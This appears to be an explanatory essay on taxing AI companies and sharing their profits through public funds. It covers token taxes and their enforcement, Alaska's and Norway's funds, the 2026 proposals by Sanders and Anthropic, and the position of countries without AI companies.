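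A company could cheat by reporting fewer tokens than it sold. Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud companies check the count, since many models run on their computers. If the check failed, the company would pay a standard amount based on average use of that kind of model. As a last resort, inspectors would examine how the model produced its answers.

Nobody yet has a reliable way to do the first two checks, so for now the inspectors would have to look inside the models. Companies would probably resist this to protect their secrets. A model may also produce a long chain of hidden reasoning before a short answer, which makes tokens hard to count from outside. Some AI companies own the cloud that runs their models, so they would be checking themselves.

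A bigger gap in the proposal is that a company can download a free model and run it on its own chips without buying tokens. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips to help find such users.

### What a tax authority must see and seize

Every tax requires the authority to find something of value and take it if the owner won't pay.

| Tax | What the authority must see | What it could seize |
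|---|---|---|
| Tax on AI services for consumers | What each provider sells and where its customers live | Payments that pass through local banks |
| Yearly tax on AI capital | Who owns the chips, data centres and models, and what they are worth | Chips, buildings and bank accounts in its territory |
| One-off tax paid in shares | Which firms count as AI companies and who owns them | Shares, if it can order someone to change the register |

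A tax authority that seizes an AI company's data centre may raise little money if it can't get control of the models inside. If the bailiffs and police rely on AI systems that the company supplies, the company might be able to interfere with the collection of its own taxes.

Owners can also avoid a tax by building elsewhere. Let t be the tax rate at home, t\* the rate abroad, and c the extra cost of operating abroad, all as shares of profit before tax. A company has reason to stay only if:

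t ≤ t\* + c

If the tax rate abroad is 10% and operating there costs an extra 15% of profits, the highest rate that keeps the company at home is 25%. Moving an existing data centre costs much more than that, so a government could tax it more heavily for a while. But chips wear out or become obsolete within years, and the company could put their replacements in another country.

Countries could prevent this by agreeing on a minimum rate. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large multinational companies. The United States later threatened new taxes on investors from countries that applied parts of the deal to American companies, and in 2025 the G7 agreed to exempt American companies from those parts. A minimum tax on AI would probably need American support, because many of the leading AI companies are in the United States.

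### What happened to Alaska's dividend

Alaska has run a public wealth fund for fifty years, so it is a good test of how promises to share wealth last. In 1976 voters amended the state's constitution to save part of its oil income in the Permanent Fund. The constitution allows the state to invest the fund's principal but not to spend it. An ordinary law set a formula for paying some of the earnings to residents, and the first dividend, in 1982, was $1,000.

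Alaskans at first defended the dividend they received from the state's oil fund. In 1999 the government asked voters whether it could spend some of the fund's earnings on public services, and 83% said no. But oil prices fell, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend. Residents received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. Opponents sued, and in 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that the dividend formula did not bind the legislature or the governor, and that lawmakers had to approve the money each year like any other spending.

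Mike Dunleavy won the next election for governor after promising to pay the full dividend. He couldn't get the legislature to pay it every year, partly because voters also wanted schools and roads, and the state had no income tax to pay for them. According to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026), the legislature set the 2026 dividend at $1,000 and added $200 to help with energy costs. The 1982 dividend was also $1,000, and American prices have more than tripled since then.

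Alaska's Permanent Fund has done well. Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state as it grows* (2026) values the fund at $91.9 billion and reports that the $3.8 billion it sent to the state was about two thirds of the revenue lawmakers could spend freely. The basic dividend costs about $600 million, or 16% of that transfer.

By the time war with Iran raised oil prices in 2026, Alaska's lawmakers had already decided to put payments to residents first when spending the extra revenue. The $200 payments were followed by $115 million for schools, fuel loans and then the state's reserves (KYUK, *Alaska schools set to receive $115M in war-driven oil revenue bonus*, 2026). The choice was hard because twelve schools had closed that year.

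Alaska's constitution protected the Permanent Fund's capital much better than ordinary law protected the dividend payments. Residents also had jobs, could vote and could go to court. People who depended on a dividend for their whole income would suffer far more from a 50% cut, and they might have less power to oppose it.

Norway's fund is much larger. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, value it at $2.2 trillion and say its returns now contribute more to the government's budget than oil does. The government spends the money on public services instead of sending people cheques, and aims to spend no more than the fund's expected long-term return, which it puts at 3%. That would be about $66 billion a year, or nearly $12,000 per person. The limit is a political guideline, and parliament can exceed it, as it did during the pandemic.

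### Proposals in 2026

The most ambitious American plan is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026, which would transfer half the stock of the largest AI companies to a public fund. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% dividend would give each American just over $1,000 a year. Leddy explains in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* that the companies would pay the tax in shares instead of cash. But AI companies still raising money for data centres may not pay such large dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares to make the payments.

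The tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million in yearly AI sales. According to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI operations. That could be difficult for a company like Google, which uses AI in its search engine.

Korinek and Lockwood treat a one-off tax on existing capital as impractical, because owners would see it as expropriation and the government could not easily commit credibly to never repeating it. The recipients have a similar worry, because a government that can take half of the AI companies for its citizens could later take the fund from them.

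Under Sanders's plan, the president would nominate the fund's seven commissioners from a bipartisan list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Recipients would not choose the commissioners, who would vote the fund's shares and could block companies' decisions. This would give the public a powerful representative inside the companies, but would also concentrate control of many rival companies in one small group.

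OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly suggested a smaller government stake of 5% in each leading American AI company (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI's Sam Altman proposes giving Trump administration 5% equity stake*). OpenAI's 5% would be worth about $42.6 billion at its valuation at the time, and any deal would probably need an act of Congress (Artvoice, *OpenAI Has Proposed Giving The US Government A 5% Stake*).

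Hill and Menke calculate that stakes of 5% in six large companies would be worth about $800 billion. If the government sold the shares in equal parts over ten years while their price rose by 10% a year, it would raise about $1.4 trillion, or roughly $400 a year for each American. The fund would then be empty, and Hill and Menke want a permanent one instead.

Other proposals give companies or individuals more control:

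- Anthropic has explored a "digital dividend", which would pay Americans from taxes on the AI industry.
- In October it also announced Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approve, and its board may add 2% for each 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline.
- Elon Musk said he intends to give every American child one share in SpaceX, as Mint's *Safety net cue* reports.

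Anthropic's fund could pay some groups of people directly, but the company will wholly own it, so recipients will have no say unless Anthropic gives them one. The fund and the pledges by founders and employees together commit about 20% of Anthropic's shares to the public good, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*. Under Musk's plan, children would own their shares, but one share each would give them very little income or influence.

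### People in countries without AI companies

The Sanders bill would pay nothing to a farmer in Malawi, who, unlike an American, can't vote against members of Congress if he dislikes how they share AI profits. Rich countries spend about a fifth of their national income on pensions, healthcare and other social support at home. In 2024 the main donor countries gave 0.33% of theirs in foreign aid, less than half of the 0.7% target that the United Nations adopted in 1970. Foreigners' lack of a vote can help explain this gap, but voters may also care more about people they feel close to.

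Token taxes would give poorer countries some income of their own, because companies would pay where their customers live. But the tax takes a share of spending, which is low in poor countries. If 50 million people spent $2 billion a year on AI services, a 10% tax would raise $200 million, or $4 per person.

The companies' home government might also object. When European countries introduced taxes on digital services, the United States threatened them with tariffs. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries act in groups, since a market as large as the European Union is harder to punish. But the home government may still be able to cut off the service altogether. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to restrict foreigners' access to its models over security concerns. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreigners, so it shut off the models for everyone until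 the government lifted the order.

Countries with land, water and electricity can ask for something in return for hosting data centres. Malaysia required Google to spend 600 million ringgit on water infrastructure and train 1,000 people as part of a $15 billion investment, according to Lowyat.NET's *PM: Govt Exploring AI Wealth Fund For Malaysians* (2026). Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has also asked two ministries to study a national AI fund, though the government hasn't said how it would pay for one. After a data centre is running, Malaysia could threaten to seize it, as governments once seized oil fields. But Google could withdraw its software and leave Malaysia with only the buildings and chips.

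A country without AI companies could also buy shares in foreign ones. Norway's fund already invests only abroad. The country's ownership would then depend on foreign registers, courts and police. In 2022 the United States, the European Union and their allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves after Russia invaded Ukraine. Few countries would give foreign governments such a strong reason to freeze their assets, but any country that invested abroad would still need those governments' permission to use its money.

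### Acting early

Trammell and Ho warn that the range of politically possible plans may begin to shrink. This would be likely once people lost the bargaining power they now have as workers and soldiers. Irwin and colleagues want governments to introduce token taxes before they lose their reasons to look after citizens.

Public stakes in companies may also be cheaper before AI has transformed the economy. Korinek and Lockwood compare such stakes to insurance, because the stakes would earn little if AI stalled and a lot if it replaced workers and revenue from wage taxes collapsed. The US government bought about 10% of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion in August 2025, and Artvoice reports that the stake was worth $67 billion within a year. One successful purchase proves little, and governments can also choose badly. A fund that bought only today's AI companies might miss those that eventually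 earn most of the profits.

In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may want the government as a shareholder to insure themselves against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit. In *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, Kimball (2026) warns that, as a shareholder, the government would have a reason to make sure the companies never fail. If millions of people relied on the companies' dividends, a regulator might hesitate to ban a profitable but dangerous model.

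Governments could instead ask for a stake only when the public provides something valuable. Progress' *We squandered the North Sea oil windfall* proposes a British fund that would collect royalties on public data and payments for scarce electricity grid connections. Owners would have less reason to call this expropriation, but the fund would grow slowly and might still be small when people needed it.

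Public funds can also enrich the people who run them. Malaysia set up a state investment fund called 1MDB in 2009, and American prosecutors later estimated that officials and their associates stole more than $4.5 billion from it. Investigators made little progress in Malaysia until voters removed the prime minister, Najib Razak, in 2018. A court later convicted him. His removal and conviction depended on soldiers, police and officials accepting the election result.

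This is a reason to create a fund while elections still have that effect, even if its first design is poor. But a later government could easily weaken rules that are easy for voters to improve. Alaska made its fund's principal hard to spend but left the dividend to ordinary politics. People without wages would need stronger protection for the payments too, perhaps a constitutional minimum, with courts and officials willing to enforce it against the government.
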